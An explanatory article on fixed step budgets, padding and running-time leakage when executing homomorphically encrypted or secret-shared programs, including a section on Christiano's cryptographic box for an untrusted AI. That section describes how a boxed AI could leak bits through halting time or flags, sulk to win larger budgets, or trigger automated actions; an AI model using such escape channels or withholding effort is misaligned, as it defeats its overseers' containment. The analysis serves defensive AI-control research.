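# Fixed step bounds and halting when running encrypted programs

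## Why an encrypted program cannot show that it has finished

Homomorphic encryption lets anyone compute on encrypted data and get an encrypted result, without the decryption key. A hospital could send encrypted patient records to a cloud provider, the provider could compute a statistic over them, and only the hospital could read the answer. The provider in this example is the evaluator, which runs the computation and holds no decryption key, and the hospital is the key holder, which can decrypt results. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed the idea in 1978. Craig Gentry produced the first plausible scheme for arbitrary computations in 2009, as Halevi recounts in the tutorial *Homomorphic Encryption* (2017).

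Unlike the operator of an ordinary computer, the evaluator of an encrypted program cannot see whether it is still running, because any method of seeing this would break the encryption. So either somebody must fix the number of steps in advance, or somebody with the key must decrypt a "finished" signal and tell the evaluator to stop, which reveals something about the hidden computation. The same choice comes up in cloud computing, private database queries and plans for running an untrusted AI inside encryption.

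### Computing on bits that nobody can read

Halevi illustrates the principle with a scheme that uses only whole numbers. The secret key is a large odd number p. To encrypt a bit b, which is 0 or 1, the key holder picks random whole numbers q and r, with r small, and computes c = pq + 2r + b. To decrypt, the key holder finds the distance from c to the nearest multiple of p. The bit is 1 if that distance is odd and 0 if it is even.

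With p = 1001, which is far too small for real use, the numbers 5012 (5 × 1001 + 7) and 8013 (8 × 1001 + 5) both encrypt 1. Somebody who does not know p can still add or multiply them. The sum, 13,025, is 12 more than a multiple of 1001, so it decrypts to 0, which is 1 + 1 modulo 2. The product, 40,161,156, is 35 more than a multiple of 1001, so it decrypts to 1, which is 1 × 1.

Additions and multiplications of bits are enough to build any Boolean circuit, a fixed network of logic gates through which data pass once, from inputs to outputs. An evaluator who can add and multiply can therefore run anything written as a circuit. But a circuit has no loops. To turn "repeat until finished" into a circuit, the programmer has to copy out the body of the loop a fixed number of times, chosen before any data arrive. *Secure numerical simulations using fully homomorphic encryption* (2024) gives the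 working rule that no conditional or loop may depend on an encrypted value, so the evaluator computes every branch and applies a mask to keep the right result.

So far the evaluator knows which program it is running. To hide the program as well, the key holder encrypts its instructions together with the data and sends both as input to a public interpreter, a circuit that carries out one instruction of whatever program it receives. In *Virtual Secure Platform*, Matsuoka, Banno and colleagues (2020) built such an interpreter as a complete processor that accepts programs compiled from C. The evaluator knows the processor's wiring, the sizes of its memories and how many clock cycles to run, but not the instructions, the data or the result. It runs the program by evaluating the same processor circuit once per cycle.

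### A step that changes nothing after the program has halted

The Collatz rule makes a convenient example program. It halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. Starting from 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which takes 8 steps.

One encrypted step of this program computes both branches. Let b be the last binary digit of the current number x, so that b is 1 when x is odd. Then

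next state = (1 − b) × (x / 2) + b × (3x + 1)

For odd x the halving circuit just drops the last digit and produces a useless number, which the weight 0 removes.

The evaluator will probably run this step more often than the program needs, and the surplus steps can do damage. The rule sends 1 to 4, then to 2, then back to 1. An evaluator who started from 6 and ran 118 steps would return an encrypted 2. The remedy is a done-flag d, an encrypted bit that becomes 1 when the hidden program halts, and a step that uses it as a weight:

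new state = d × old state + (1 − d) × next state

While d is 0, the program advances. Once d is 1, every later step returns the old state unchanged. Each step also updates the flag to d + (1 − d) × h, where h is 1 if the next state is a halting state and 0 otherwise, so d stays 1 once it is set. The evaluator performs the same additions and multiplications whether d is 0 or 1, on ciphertexts that look equally random. Matsuoka and colleagues instead keep a finished program in place by ending each compiled program with an instruction that jumps to its own address. The processor sets an encrypted termination flag when it detects that jump.

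Chialva and Dooms (2018) studied selection by weights in general in *Conditionals in Homomorphic Encryption, and Machine Learning Applications*. They start from a theorem that any algorithm needs only sequence, selection and iteration, and find that selecting a path at run time conflicts with the security requirement. They instead multiply the wanted elements by 1 and the unwanted ones by 0. Since nobody without the key can tell which elements have become zero, the evaluator has to keep all of them until decryption. Their weights come from polynomial approximations and only approach 0 and 1, which may be accurate enough for a single selection but not for a done-flag d. If d were 0.99, each idle step would mix 1% of the unwanted next state into the answer, and after 110 idle steps the answer would keep only about a third of its weight. Keeping the finished state unchanged requires exact bits,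 which gate-by-gate schemes such as the one underlying *Virtual Secure Platform* provide.

### Why the evaluator cannot stop by itself

The standard requirement on an encryption scheme is semantic security. An adversary picks two messages of equal length, someone else encrypts one of them, and the adversary must guess which. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can guess noticeably better than chance. Halevi defines the adversary's advantage as the difference between the probabilities that it gives a particular answer in the two cases, and requires this advantage to be negligible.

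Now suppose that a public procedure existed which ran an encrypted program and stopped when the program halted.

1. The adversary submits two messages: the Collatz program with input 6, and the same program with input 27. In seven binary digits the inputs are 0000110 and 0011011, so the messages have equal length.
2. Somebody encrypts one of them and hands over the ciphertext.
3. The adversary starts the self-stopping procedure and counts. From 6 the program takes 8 steps, from 27 it takes 111.
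4. If the run ends at step 8, the adversary answers "6". If it is still going at step 9, the adversary answers "27".

This adversary is never wrong, so its advantage is 1 and the scheme is broken. A secure scheme therefore cannot have such a procedure, however the procedure works. An unreliable procedure would also break the scheme. If it stopped by step 50 in 60 per cent of runs on 6 and in 50 per cent of runs on 27, the adversary's advantage would be 0.1, which is far from negligible.

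*Secure numerical simulations using fully homomorphic encryption* points out that if a processor could branch on encrypted values, an attacker could do more than tell two inputs apart. The attacker could compare a secret with known values and find it by bisection, which takes at most seven comparisons for any whole number from 0 to 99. Halevi mentions a related limit on memory. An ordinary computer fetches entry i of a table in one step, but an evaluator cannot do so when i is encrypted. The reason is the same, since skipping an entry would reveal that i did not point to it.

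The argument does not apply when every input of a given length takes the same number of steps. The step count then reveals nothing about the input beyond its length, so the programmer can write the loop count into the circuit. The argument also assumes that the evaluator works alone, because a key holder who decrypts the done-flag can end a run early, though this has a drawback discussed below.

Even if a less strict encryption lets the evaluator notice when a program has finished, the run may still have to be padded to keep the input secret. In the design described in *Blind Turing-Machines* (Rass, 2013), the evaluator holds a token for testing whether two ciphertexts contain the same thing, and uses it to look up each move of the machine. The evaluator can therefore follow the course of a computation, which can reveal encrypted values. In division by repeated subtraction, for example, counting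 the subtractions gives the quotient even if it is encrypted. Rass therefore pads the run with a second machine, which takes a fixed number of steps for any input of a given length, and the run ends only when both machines have halted.

### What a step budget loses and what it wastes

Suppose the key holder will send a secret starting number from 1 to 99. The evaluator needs a step budget, a number of steps fixed before the run.

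With a budget of 100 steps, the evaluator returns an unfinished result for 15 of the 99 starting numbers. When the starting number is 27, the hidden state after 100 steps is 53, the done-flag is 0, and eleven steps remain. Only the key holder learns that the run is unfinished, by decrypting the result.

The slowest start below 100 is 97, which takes 118 steps, so a budget of 118 gives the right result for all 99 starts. The evaluator must then carry out padding, which is any step after the hidden program has halted. A run on 27 contains 7 padding steps and a run on 6 contains 110. The program needs 31.5 steps on average, but the evaluator always carries out 118, a padding factor of about 3.7. Most of this padding is due to a few slow inputs. 83 of the 99 starts finish within 35 steps, and the budget has to be larger than that only because of the other 16.

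Real programs can have a far larger gap between their typical and worst-case running times. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2013) observe in *How to Run Turing Machines on Encrypted Data* that nearly all schemes of the time modelled algorithms as circuits and so ran as slowly as the algorithm's worst case. In *Overcoming the Worst-Case Curse for Cryptographic Constructions*, the same group gives the example of the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which is fast on typical inputs but takes exponential time on rare ones. A step bound large enough for the rare inputs would make the encrypted version too slow to be useful on the typical ones. Moving from circuits to other models of the computer has not removed the problem. Hamlin, Holmgren and colleagues (2019), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for RAMs*, designed encryption for programs that jump around in memory, but the running time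 they aim for is still close to the program's worst case.

Finding the budget is also a problem. The figure of 118 comes from running all 99 cases unencrypted, which defeats the purpose of outsourcing them. No general method can predict how many clock cycles an arbitrary program will take. Matsuoka and colleagues note that such a method would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. For the Collatz program, nobody has proved that every starting number reaches 1, so nobody can guarantee that any budget is enough if the starting number can be any size.

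### Noise, depth and continuing a run later

Whether a budget can grow after the run has begun depends on the encryption scheme. In the example with p = 1001, the product of two encrypted ones lay 35 above a multiple of the key, a distance cryptographers call noise. Multiplying the product by itself gives a noise of 35 × 35 = 1225, which is more than half of 1001. The result lies 224 above the nearest multiple, and because 224 is even, it decrypts to 0 instead of 1. Every fully homomorphic scheme since Gentry's has had to deal with this growth in noise, though later designs slow it a good deal.

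In a leveled scheme, whoever generates the keys chooses a maximum depth, the largest number of gates on any path from input to output, and picks parameters large enough to support it. If one interpreter step has depth D and the budget is T steps, the keys must allow for a depth of about T × D, so the budget is set when the keys are generated. If the done-flag is still 0 after the last step, the evaluator cannot reliably continue. The key holder would have to decrypt the intermediate state and encrypt it again, or start over with larger keys.

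Gentry's remedy is bootstrapping, which refreshes a noisy ciphertext without revealing the bit it encrypts. The key holder publishes an encryption of the secret key. The evaluator then runs the scheme's decryption procedure homomorphically, with the encrypted key as input and the noisy ciphertext built in as a constant. The output is a new encryption of the same bit, and its noise depends only on the decryption procedure, however long the earlier computation was. This works if the scheme can evaluate its own decryption procedure plus one more gate before the noise grows too large. When a key encrypts itself, security also depends on the assumption that doing so is safe.

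Bootstrapping removes the need to know the number of steps when generating the keys, which is the reason Matsuoka and colleagues give for using it. Their evaluator runs the number of cycles the key holder has specified, then saves a snapshot of the encrypted registers and memory. The key holder decrypts the result and checks the termination flag. If the flag is still 0, the key holder specifies more cycles and the evaluator resumes from the snapshot. The evaluator still cannot tell whether the program has halted, and with bootstrapping it could keep running a halted program forever.

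### Fixing the budget, revealing the time, or revealing it roughly

Any scheme that hides a program needs a rule for when to stop, and what an observer learns depends on the rule. Leakage, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes an observer can tell apart. For example, the 99 Collatz starting values have 45 different running times, so revealing exactly when the run stops leaks log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

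Under a fixed budget every run looks alike, so there is only one outcome and the leakage is zero. The key holder bears the full overhead of the padding and accepts that some runs may come back unfinished. The key holder must also base the budget on public facts, such as the length of the input. Requesting 8 steps for the input 6 and 111 for the input 27 would reveal the running time before the run began.

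Revealing the running time removes the need for padding. The evaluator gets what Goldwasser and colleagues call input-specific running time, meaning that the running time depends on the actual input. They argue that revealing it is harmless for many programs and often the only way to make the encryption usable. It is harmful if the evaluator can choose the program, because the evaluator could learn the secret bit by bit with programs that loop for a million steps when a given bit is 1 and halt at once when it is 0. Goldwasser and colleagues prevent this by having the key holder lock one program and one input together in a token, so that the evaluator can run only that pair. The evaluator can then stop on time without further help from the key holder. This is consistent with the argument above because the scheme deliberately gives up secrecy of the running time. The scheme relies on strong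 cryptographic assumptions that were very new at the time, and the paper presents it as a proof of concept.

A compromise is to decrypt the done-flag at a few chosen step counts. In the Collatz case, checking the flag once after step 35 leaks one bit and cuts the average run from 118 steps to about 48.

These figures assume that the evaluator sends the real flag for decryption. A dishonest evaluator could send another ciphertext, such as an encrypted bit of the input or a piece of the encrypted secret key, and learn its value from whether the key holder replies "stop" or "continue". Matsuoka and colleagues recognise this problem and assume that the evaluator follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. They leave dishonest evaluators to future work, and suggest combining a more resistant form of encryption with proofs that the evaluator carried out the computation as agreed.

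## Christiano's cryptographic box and its fixed running time

In December 2010 Paul Christiano, writing as a cryptographer rather than an AI researcher, posted *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* on the forum LessWrong. He wanted to use homomorphic encryption to protect the world from a program, whereas the hospital in the earlier example uses it to protect data from a cloud provider.

Christiano imagines that someone produces a design for a self-improving AI called Hal. Hal's goals are unknown and probably harmful, but it is clever enough to design a safe AI if it gets the information it wants and "a couple of hours to run". He also assumes that researchers have an automatic test that can certify an AI's code as "friendly", meaning that the AI will not harm people. They could run Hal on an ordinary computer and look only at the test result. But a running computer gives off heat and radiation,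 and he finds it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them.

Many readers doubted that anyone could build such a test. Christiano replied in a note added to the post that certifying friendliness was not the core of the proposal. Hal would be a boxed AI, meaning an untrusted AI run so that only selected, limited outputs reach the outside. Any automatic filter could select those outputs. For a problem with a single checkable answer, the filter could be a program that checks it.

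### The steps of the plan and their time limits

In the terms used so far, the plan runs as follows.

1. The operator encrypts Hal's code, together with the information Hal needs, and keeps the secret key well away from the evaluator.
2. The evaluator runs Hal on a public interpreter. Hal writes its answer to an output channel, which is also encrypted.
3. "After some time", the operator destroys Hal and keeps only the encrypted answer.
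4. The evaluator runs the friendliness test on the encrypted answer. The result is one encrypted bit.
5. The key holder decrypts that bit. If it is 0, the answer stays encrypted and nothing more happens.
6. If the bit is 1, the evaluator runs the approved AI, still encrypted, and the key holder decrypts only the message this AI produces.

In the post, Christiano does not discuss how long "some time" should be or who decides. Before explaining the cryptography, he describes the box as a cage that Hal shares with an arbiter. When Hal hands over the code of a certifiably friendly AI, the arbiter kills Hal and replaces it with the new AI, so Hal's progress determines when it dies. In the cryptographic version, the operator destroys Hal before testing the answer. One reader summarised this as a box that kills the AI after a fixed length of time.

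The safety argument depends on that fixed length. Christiano reasons that if Hal's encrypted run had a computationally detectable effect on the world, an observer could distinguish it from the encrypted run of some benign program, which would break the encryption. Both runs must have the same number of steps, or the observer could tell them apart by step count. Memory use also needs a limit because, as a reader pointed out, a program with no official output can still disturb its computer by using ten gigabytes of memory. An interpreter can prevent this by setting aside a fixed amount before the run.

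The friendliness test also needs a step budget. Christiano says in the comments that Hal can send the test only a string of an agreed length. If the test is a proof checker with a known worst-case running time for strings of that length, the operator can calculate a sufficient budget in advance. This is much easier than predicting how long Hal needs to find the proof. But a correct proof longer than the agreed length will count as a failure.

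The budget for the approved AI is easier to overlook, because by that stage the program has passed the test. The operator still has to fix this budget before Hal starts. Hal wrote the program, so it could send information through the running time if the operator let the program run without a limit or decrypted a step count from its code. If a thousand different friendly AIs would pass the test, each with a different running time, Hal could send about 10 bits by choosing among them. Christiano's note mentions this kind of influence for problems with several valid solutions, where the AI can choose which one to give. Fixing the budget in advance keeps the running time from adding to that influence.

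### Signalling by pausing

In 2010, readers asked whether Hal could send signals through the way its computation ran. One suggested that it might encode a threat in its pattern of branches. Another thought it might use the radiation from a processor's jump instruction to interfere with a wireless network. Someone replied that Hal could not control the timing or result of such an instruction without breaking the encryption. Christiano answered that an outsider could not even tell whether the AI had given up.

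A later comment, which mentions the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws disclosed in 2018, made the objection more specific. The commenter argued that if the AI can pause, or do the equivalent by running a tight loop, it could alternate pauses with long and short computations to produce a kind of Morse code. The commenter conceded that this exact method was probably naive but expected a superintelligence to find something like it.

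Christiano answered that nobody could give a homomorphically encrypted computation the ability to pause, since the evaluator's work cannot depend on what the AI is thinking, and that this guarantees such computations are slow in practice. He also explained why Meltdown and Spectre are a poor comparison. A leak from the computer doing the encrypting is dangerous because cryptographers assume that it keeps its secrets perfectly, but they assume that an adversary already controls the computer running the encrypted program.

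Christiano's answer is right if the budget is fixed. The evaluator computes the same gates whether Hal works for all 1,000 interpreter cycles or finishes after 10 and loops for the rest. Real hardware might run slightly hotter or slower on some ciphertexts than on others, but this does not help Hal either. The evaluator already holds all the ciphertexts, and by assumption no efficient procedure can extract anything from them, including one that measures the heat they produce.

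A fixed running time no longer prevents leaks once somebody decrypts a done-flag. Suppose the operator wants to avoid paying for two full hours of computation if Hal finishes early, so the key holder checks the flag once a minute. A tight loop now has a visible effect because it delays when the flag becomes 1. Hal can finish in any of 120 minutes or not at all, and these 121 outcomes can carry about 6.9 bits, although the friendliness test was supposed to release only one.

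A done-flag still reveals much less than Morse code would, because it changes only once in a run. The operator would see repeated pauses if they decrypted a flag that could return to 0, such as an "idle" flag for lending the machine to other users while Hal had nothing to do. With 120 checks, Hal could then send 120 bits, enough for fifteen characters of ordinary text. Both flags save computation by reintroducing the ability to pause. Christiano's remark about slowness refers to the extra computation needed without that ability.

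### A hostile program and an unwitting receiver

One reader thought the encryption was pointless because only the operator could attack it, and the operator could choose not to. The reader recommended an ordinary sandbox that wipes its memory afterwards. Christiano replied that he was worried about the AI manipulating the hardware it ran on.

The disagreement comes from a reversal of roles. In cloud computing, the evaluator is the adversary and tries to learn about the data, while the program is not designed to leak it. In the box, the program is the adversary, while the people around it follow the protocol and hope to see only an approved answer. Semantic security covers both situations because it prevents information from passing from the ciphertext to anyone without the key, whether the evaluator is trying to extract it or the program is trying to leak it. It does not cover what the key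 holder chooses to decrypt, which is where the reversal matters.

An honest program's running time depends on its input by accident. In the Collatz example, 5.5 bits is the maximum leakage, and an observer usually learns less because many starting values share a running time. Hal, however, can choose when to stop and can use rare running times as easily as common ones, so the maximum is the right figure for a boxed AI. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that revealing the running time is harmless for many programs, but they had in mind programs that were not trying to communicate, so their argument does not carry over to the box.

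The receiver does not have to understand the message, or know that there is one. If a data centre automatically orders more hardware whenever a job lasts over an hour, Hal can trigger an order by running for 61 minutes. Hal would have to know the rule, but the plan lets it have any information about the world.

The reversal also changes who needs watching. Matsuoka and colleagues had to worry about an evaluator who sends the wrong ciphertext for decryption. The operator of a box has little reason to do this, because it would only help Hal get a message out. The risk now comes from the key holder, who in cloud computing owns the data and may read everything. A reader worried that after a failed test someone might decrypt the rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano agreed this was a problem and hoped to destroy the original key, leaving a restricted one that could decrypt only legitimate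 output.

### What a "no" leaves open

The output is 0 whenever the test fails, whatever the reason. Christiano writes that in this case Hal would apparently rather not provide a friendly AI, but Hal may also have tried and failed, needed more time, or designed a friendly AI that the test did not recognise. This last case could be common, because a usable test must never pass a harmful AI, and the commenters were willing to have it reject some good ones in return.

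The operator could decrypt a done-flag along with the test result to distinguish "finished and rejected" from "not finished". This gives three possible results instead of two, so the leakage rises from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits. The flag is of little use to the operator, though, because Hal controls when it halts. A hostile AI that wants more time can leave the flag at 0, and its run will look the same as that of an honest AI that was given too few steps.

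So after a "no", an operator who hoped for a "yes" has a reason to try again with a larger budget. One reader argued that this could make sulking Hal's best strategy. After a failure, the researchers might run a similar design with more resources, and that AI would be much more likely to pursue Hal's goals than any friendly AI Hal could have built. Another reader compared Hal to an inventor locked in a dungeon by a dictator and ordered to build a weapon. The inventor keeps producing impressive prototypes and asking for more materials while looking for a way out. Others correctly objected that Hal cannot show anyone a prototype, but silence may still get Hal more resources if the operator takes it as a sign that the budget was too small.

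Another reader gave a moral reason for extending a run. Hal might create humanlike minds inside the box, and they would die when the operator switched the box off. Hal would not need to say so, because the operator could work it out beforehand.

The best protection is probably to decide before the first run how many attempts to make and how long each may run. The operator then has no decision to make after a "no", although each attempt still releases a bit of information. Repeated attempts also duplicate computation, because the plan destroys Hal before anyone sees the result and each longer attempt has to start from the beginning. The snapshots that Matsuoka and colleagues use would avoid this repeated work, but they would also preserve Hal between attempts.

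### Sharing the program among three computers

In his reply about pausing, Christiano wrote that he thought the proposal's cryptography was fine, but that he no longer endorsed the proposal or considered it interesting. He did not explain why. He added that indistinguishability obfuscation would now be the more natural tool, though even less competitive. Roughly, this scrambles a program so that anyone can run it and read its output without learning how it works. A scrambled filter with the secret key hidden inside could publish an approved answer without a key holder. It would still have to publish the answer at a fixed step, or Hal could signal by choosing when it appeared.

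Lysandre Terrisse returned to the idea in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023), which proposed using a quantum encryption scheme and decrypting nothing. A reader asked how anyone would then know whether the AI had worked. Terrisse answered that running a superintelligence is never useful, and that the box is only meant to limit the damage if somebody does it anyway. Such a box has no stopping problem, because nobody is waiting for a result and the operator can switch it off at any time. Terrisse later found a flaw in the quantum scheme.

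In a July 2026 comment on Christiano's post, Terrisse proposed using secure multi-party computation instead, in which several computers jointly run a program that none of them can read. Terrisse objected that homomorphic encryption relies on unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and that it is slow. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) had estimated that it takes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much computation as running a program normally, and judged cryptographic boxing infeasible for that reason. Multi-party computation doesn't need unproven hardness assumptions, provided the computers don't pool their information. Two groups of cryptographers discovered suitable protocols in the 1980s.

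The protocols split each secret into shares. Suppose the secret is 3 and all arithmetic is modulo 7. The owner picks a random slope, such as 5, and draws the line 3 + 5x. The first computer gets the line's value at x = 1, which is 1. The second gets the value at x = 2, which is 6, and the third gets the value at x = 3, which is 4. A single point fits exactly one line for each possible secret, so it reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power its holder has. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret.

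To add two secrets, each computer adds its own shares. To multiply two secrets, each computer multiplies its shares, but the results lie on a parabola instead of a line, and the computers have to exchange messages to get back to a line. As under homomorphic encryption, these two operations are enough for any circuit. (Terrisse's program uses a number system with four elements in place of arithmetic modulo 7.)

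Terrisse's demonstration used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead, in which each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. With a suitable starting pattern the grid can carry out any computation, so it serves as the secret program and the rules serve as the public interpreter. One of Christiano's readers had suggested the Game of Life in 2010, reasoning that an evaluator that has to process every memory location at every step might as well have all of them do something useful. Terrisse's program took about one second per timestep to run a large pattern called Breeder 1, roughly three times as long as the same program took without protection.

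Sharing the secret still requires a step budget. No computer can tell from its shares whether the hidden computation has finished, so all three run the rules for a publicly known number of timesteps. Terrisse explains in a footnote how the owner can avoid revealing the number of timesteps the computation actually needs. The owner builds a register into the grid that stores the result once it appears, so extra timesteps do no harm. The computers then learn only an upper bound, which Terrisse says the owner can set extremely high.

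A high bound makes the run much longer, though. Suppose the hidden computation needs a million timesteps, the public bound is a billion, and a protected step takes 3 times as long as an unprotected one. The slowdown factor is 3 and the padding factor is 1,000, so the run takes 3,000 times as long as the unprotected computation. If each protected step takes one second, the run takes almost 32 years, whereas without padding it would take 12 days.

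The factor of 3 also leaves out communication time, because the demonstration kept all three sets of shares on one machine. A real box would need three separate computers. Any two of them could reconstruct the secret if their shares leaked to each other, even by accidental radio signals, so Terrisse recommends placing them at least a kilometre apart. A signal takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel that far, and the computers must exchange messages once for every layer of multiplications. If one interpreter step had 100 such layers, the computers would wait a third of a millisecond per step, which would limit them to about 3,000 steps a second.

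To stop early, the three computers would have to combine their shares of a flag that shows whether the program has finished. If they did so once a minute for two hours, Hal could send the same 6.9 bits as before.

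## A 2012 compiler for encrypted programs with loops

The padding factor accounts for the number of steps but not the computation each step requires. A program with many parts can require a lot of computation per step, because the evaluator does not know which part comes next and may have to compute all of them every time. In *Towards an Interpreter for Efficient Encrypted Computation*, Fletcher, van Dijk and Devadas (2012) looked for ways to reduce this computation in programs with loops and recursion. They meant their methods for an automatic compiler, but transformed their two example programs by hand and left the compiler to future work.

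In their setting the program is public and only the data are encrypted. The evaluator divides the program into basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions with one way in and one way out. A block usually ends in a branch, such as "go to block 4 if a is less than b, otherwise go to block 5". Since a and b are encrypted, the outcome of the branch is an encrypted block number, called the program counter. In the simplest method, the evaluator computes every block at every step and adds up the results:

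new state = c₁ × B₁(state) + c₂ × B₂(state) + …

Here Bⱼ(state) is the state that block j would produce. The weight cⱼ is an encrypted 1 if the program counter points to block j, and an encrypted 0 otherwise. A program with 50 blocks therefore needs 50 block computations per step, on top of the slowdown from encryption. A Turing machine would be worse, since the evaluator would also have to allow for every position of the head on the tape. *Compilation Techniques for Efficient Encrypted Computation* (2012), by the same authors, works out that translation.

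### Path levelization

Their first example finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers a and b by repeated subtraction. One pass through the loop uses these blocks:

1. Set the done-flag to 1 if a equals b, and to 0 otherwise.
2. If the flag is 1, copy a into the result r.
3. If the flag is 0, compare a with b.
4. If a is smaller, subtract a from b.
5. If a is larger, subtract b from a.

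A pass is two blocks long if it goes through block 2 and three if it goes through block 3. The program starts in block 1, and at the second step it is in block 2 or 3. At the third step it is in block 4 or 5, or already back in block 1. Because the passes differ in length, the program could be in any of the five blocks by the fifth step, and from then on the evaluator has to compute all of them at every step.

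Path levelization delays the shorter route to match the longer one. The compiler assigns each block to a level according to the longest route to it from the start of the loop. Block 1 forms the first level, blocks 2 and 3 the second, and blocks 4 and 5 the third. The evaluator computes the levels in order. If the program has gone through block 2, all the weights in the third level are 0, and an extra term in the formula carries the old state forward. Every route then ends at the same time, so the evaluator knows that each new pass begins in block 1, and it computes each block only once per pass.

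The evaluator knows the program counter at that point, so it can replace the noisy encrypted value with a fresh constant. The program counter then almost certainly never needs bootstrapping. Each data variable also needs only one multiplication per pass instead of three.

Another option is to follow each complete route through the loop body separately and select the right result at the end. Fletcher and colleagues rejected this because the number of routes can grow exponentially. Twenty consecutive yes-or-no branches give about a million routes, while levelization needs only a few dozen blocks. Later work made the idea more attractive by discarding impossible routes. In *COIL*, Malik and Kulkarni describe a program that tests whether x − 1 < y and then whether x < y + 1. For whole numbers the two tests always agree, so only two of the four routes can occur. Their compiler often produced code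 more than ten times faster than other compilers did, but it still needs a public upper bound on the number of passes through each loop.

### Conditional fixed points

The original GCD program loops until a equals b. As in the Collatz program, a fixed number of passes replaces this condition, and a done-flag makes the extra passes harmless. Fletcher and colleagues call the result a fixed point because further passes don't change it once a equals b.

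Suppose a is 15, b is 6 and the budget is five passes.

| Pass | a and b at the start | Done-flag | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15, 6 | 0 | a becomes 9 |
| 2 | 9, 6 | 0 | a becomes 3 |
| 3 | 3, 6 | 0 | b becomes 3 |
| 4 | 3, 3 | 1 | r becomes 3 |
| 5 | 3, 3 | 1 | r stays 3 |

The fifth pass is padding. With a budget of three passes, a and b would both end with the right answer, but the run would look unfinished to the key holder. The flag would still be 0, because the program sets it only at the start of the next pass.

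### Who decrypts what

The key holder sends the encrypted data and a step budget, as in *Virtual Secure Platform*. The evaluator stops when the budget runs out and returns the whole encrypted state. The key holder then decrypts the program counter. If it points to the final block, the key holder also decrypts the result. Otherwise, the state is intermediate.

This exchange takes two messages, and the key holder does one round of decryption. If the key holder then sends nothing more, the evaluator does not find out whether the program finished, but a request for more steps reveals that it probably did not.

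### The saving per pass and the number of passes

The second example is 3-satisfiability (3SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. The usual recursive program sets one variable, calls itself to set the next, and backs up when a clause fails. Recursion is awkward under encryption because the evaluator can't tell whether a call has returned, or where in the program it returned to. Fletcher and colleagues replaced the recursive calls with a loop and an encrypted stack that records the choices made so far. Each pass examines one partial assignment and then extends it, backs up or finishes. The key holder and the evaluator agree in advance on the maximum number of variables and clauses.

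Fletcher and colleagues counted the operations in both programs by hand instead of timing them, probably because running the programs was hardly practical in 2012. They cite an implementation that took eight days to run the AES-128 cipher homomorphically on about 100 blocks of data at once.

| Program | What they counted, per pass | Every block at every step | Levelized | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
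| GCD | basic blocks | 15 | 6 | 2.5 times |
| 3SAT | operations that scan the stack or the formula | 35 | 7 | 5 times |

The figure of 15 comes from three steps with five blocks each. The levelized version computes the five blocks once each, plus one operation that carries the old state forward. For 3SAT, the simple method performs seven computationally heavy operations at each of five steps, and levelization performs each of them once. Levelization avoids repeating blocks within a pass, so it can reduce the work by at most a factor equal to the number of steps in a pass, however many blocks the program has.

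Levelization does not reduce the number of passes, which can matter far more. For a 3SAT formula with 20 variables, the program needs 20 passes if the first assignment it tries works, but 2,097,150 in the worst case, when it visits every partial assignment. Running the worst-case number of passes when 20 would do is a padding factor of about 100,000, so a fivefold saving is small by comparison. *SoK* (2021), a survey of compilers for homomorphic encryption, similarly concludes that simulating variable-length loops is possible if they have a bound, but quickly becomes infeasible in practice. Google's compiler, described in *A General Purpose Transpiler for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2021), accepts only loops with a fixed number of passes and does not support recursion.

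The choice of algorithm also affects the budget. Fletcher and colleagues' GCD program uses subtraction instead of division to keep the example simple. They write that it needs a number of passes proportional to the logarithm of b, but that is true of Euclid's algorithm with division, not subtraction. If a is the largest 100-bit number and b is 1, subtraction takes about 10³⁰ passes. Division takes fewer than 150 passes for any two 100-bit numbers, although each encrypted division takes a loop of about 100 steps. Under a fixed budget, the programmer should choose the algorithm with the best worst case, even if another is faster on typical inputs.

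For nested loops, Fletcher and colleagues suggest using public statistics to set a budget below the worst case. In their example, an outer loop runs 100 times, and each time the inner loop needs between 0 and 10 passes, distributed like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. A guaranteed budget is 1,000 inner passes. Instead, the evaluator always runs the inner loop for 5 passes. If that is too few, the program counter stays at the start of the inner loop, which resumes on the next outer pass. About 37 per cent of the inner loops need a second attempt, and the chance that more than 60 of the 100 do is about one in a million. Allowing for 60 second attempts gives 160 outer passes and 800 inner ones. This saves 200 inner passes but adds 60 outer ones, so it is worthwhile only if the inner loop accounts for most of the computation. The schedule reveals nothing about the data because it depends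 only on the distribution. But with a third loop around the other two, a program can get stuck in an unfinished inner loop and never recover.

### Is the number of steps the least the evaluator can learn?

Fletcher and colleagues claim in their abstract that the evaluator learns an estimate of the number of steps the computation requires, and that this is "the least amount of leakage possible". They prove a narrower result, that an evaluator with a procedure for detecting when an encrypted run has finished could use it to decrypt anything.

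The GCD program illustrates the proof. With a detection procedure, the evaluator would find that the run on 15 and 6 takes 4 passes. It can also flip a bit of an encrypted number without reading the number, by adding an encrypted 1 to that bit. Flipping the last bit of 15 gives 14, and the run on 14 and 6 takes 5 passes. The evaluator does not need to know the inputs, because it can try different flips until the number of passes changes.

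The evaluator can then read another encrypted bit, w, by adding it to the last bit of 15 in place of the 1. The run takes 4 passes if w is 0 and 5 if w is 1. This lets the evaluator read any ciphertext, while the attack in the first section could only tell two known inputs apart. In a scheme with bootstrapping, the evaluator holds an encryption of the secret key and could read that too, one bit at a time.

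As before, the evaluator cannot discover the stopping time by itself unless the program's running time is the same for almost every input of a given length. *Efficient Oblivious Database Joins* (2020) describes a similar standard for ordinary processors, under which the program must execute the same sequence of instructions for all inputs of a given length. An evaluator that cannot discover the stopping time does not necessarily have to be told it. In the same part of their paper, Fletcher and colleagues prove that the exchange reveals nothing extra if the budget comes from information the evaluator already has. They also note that the key holder is sure to get the final result if a public upper bound on the running time exists.

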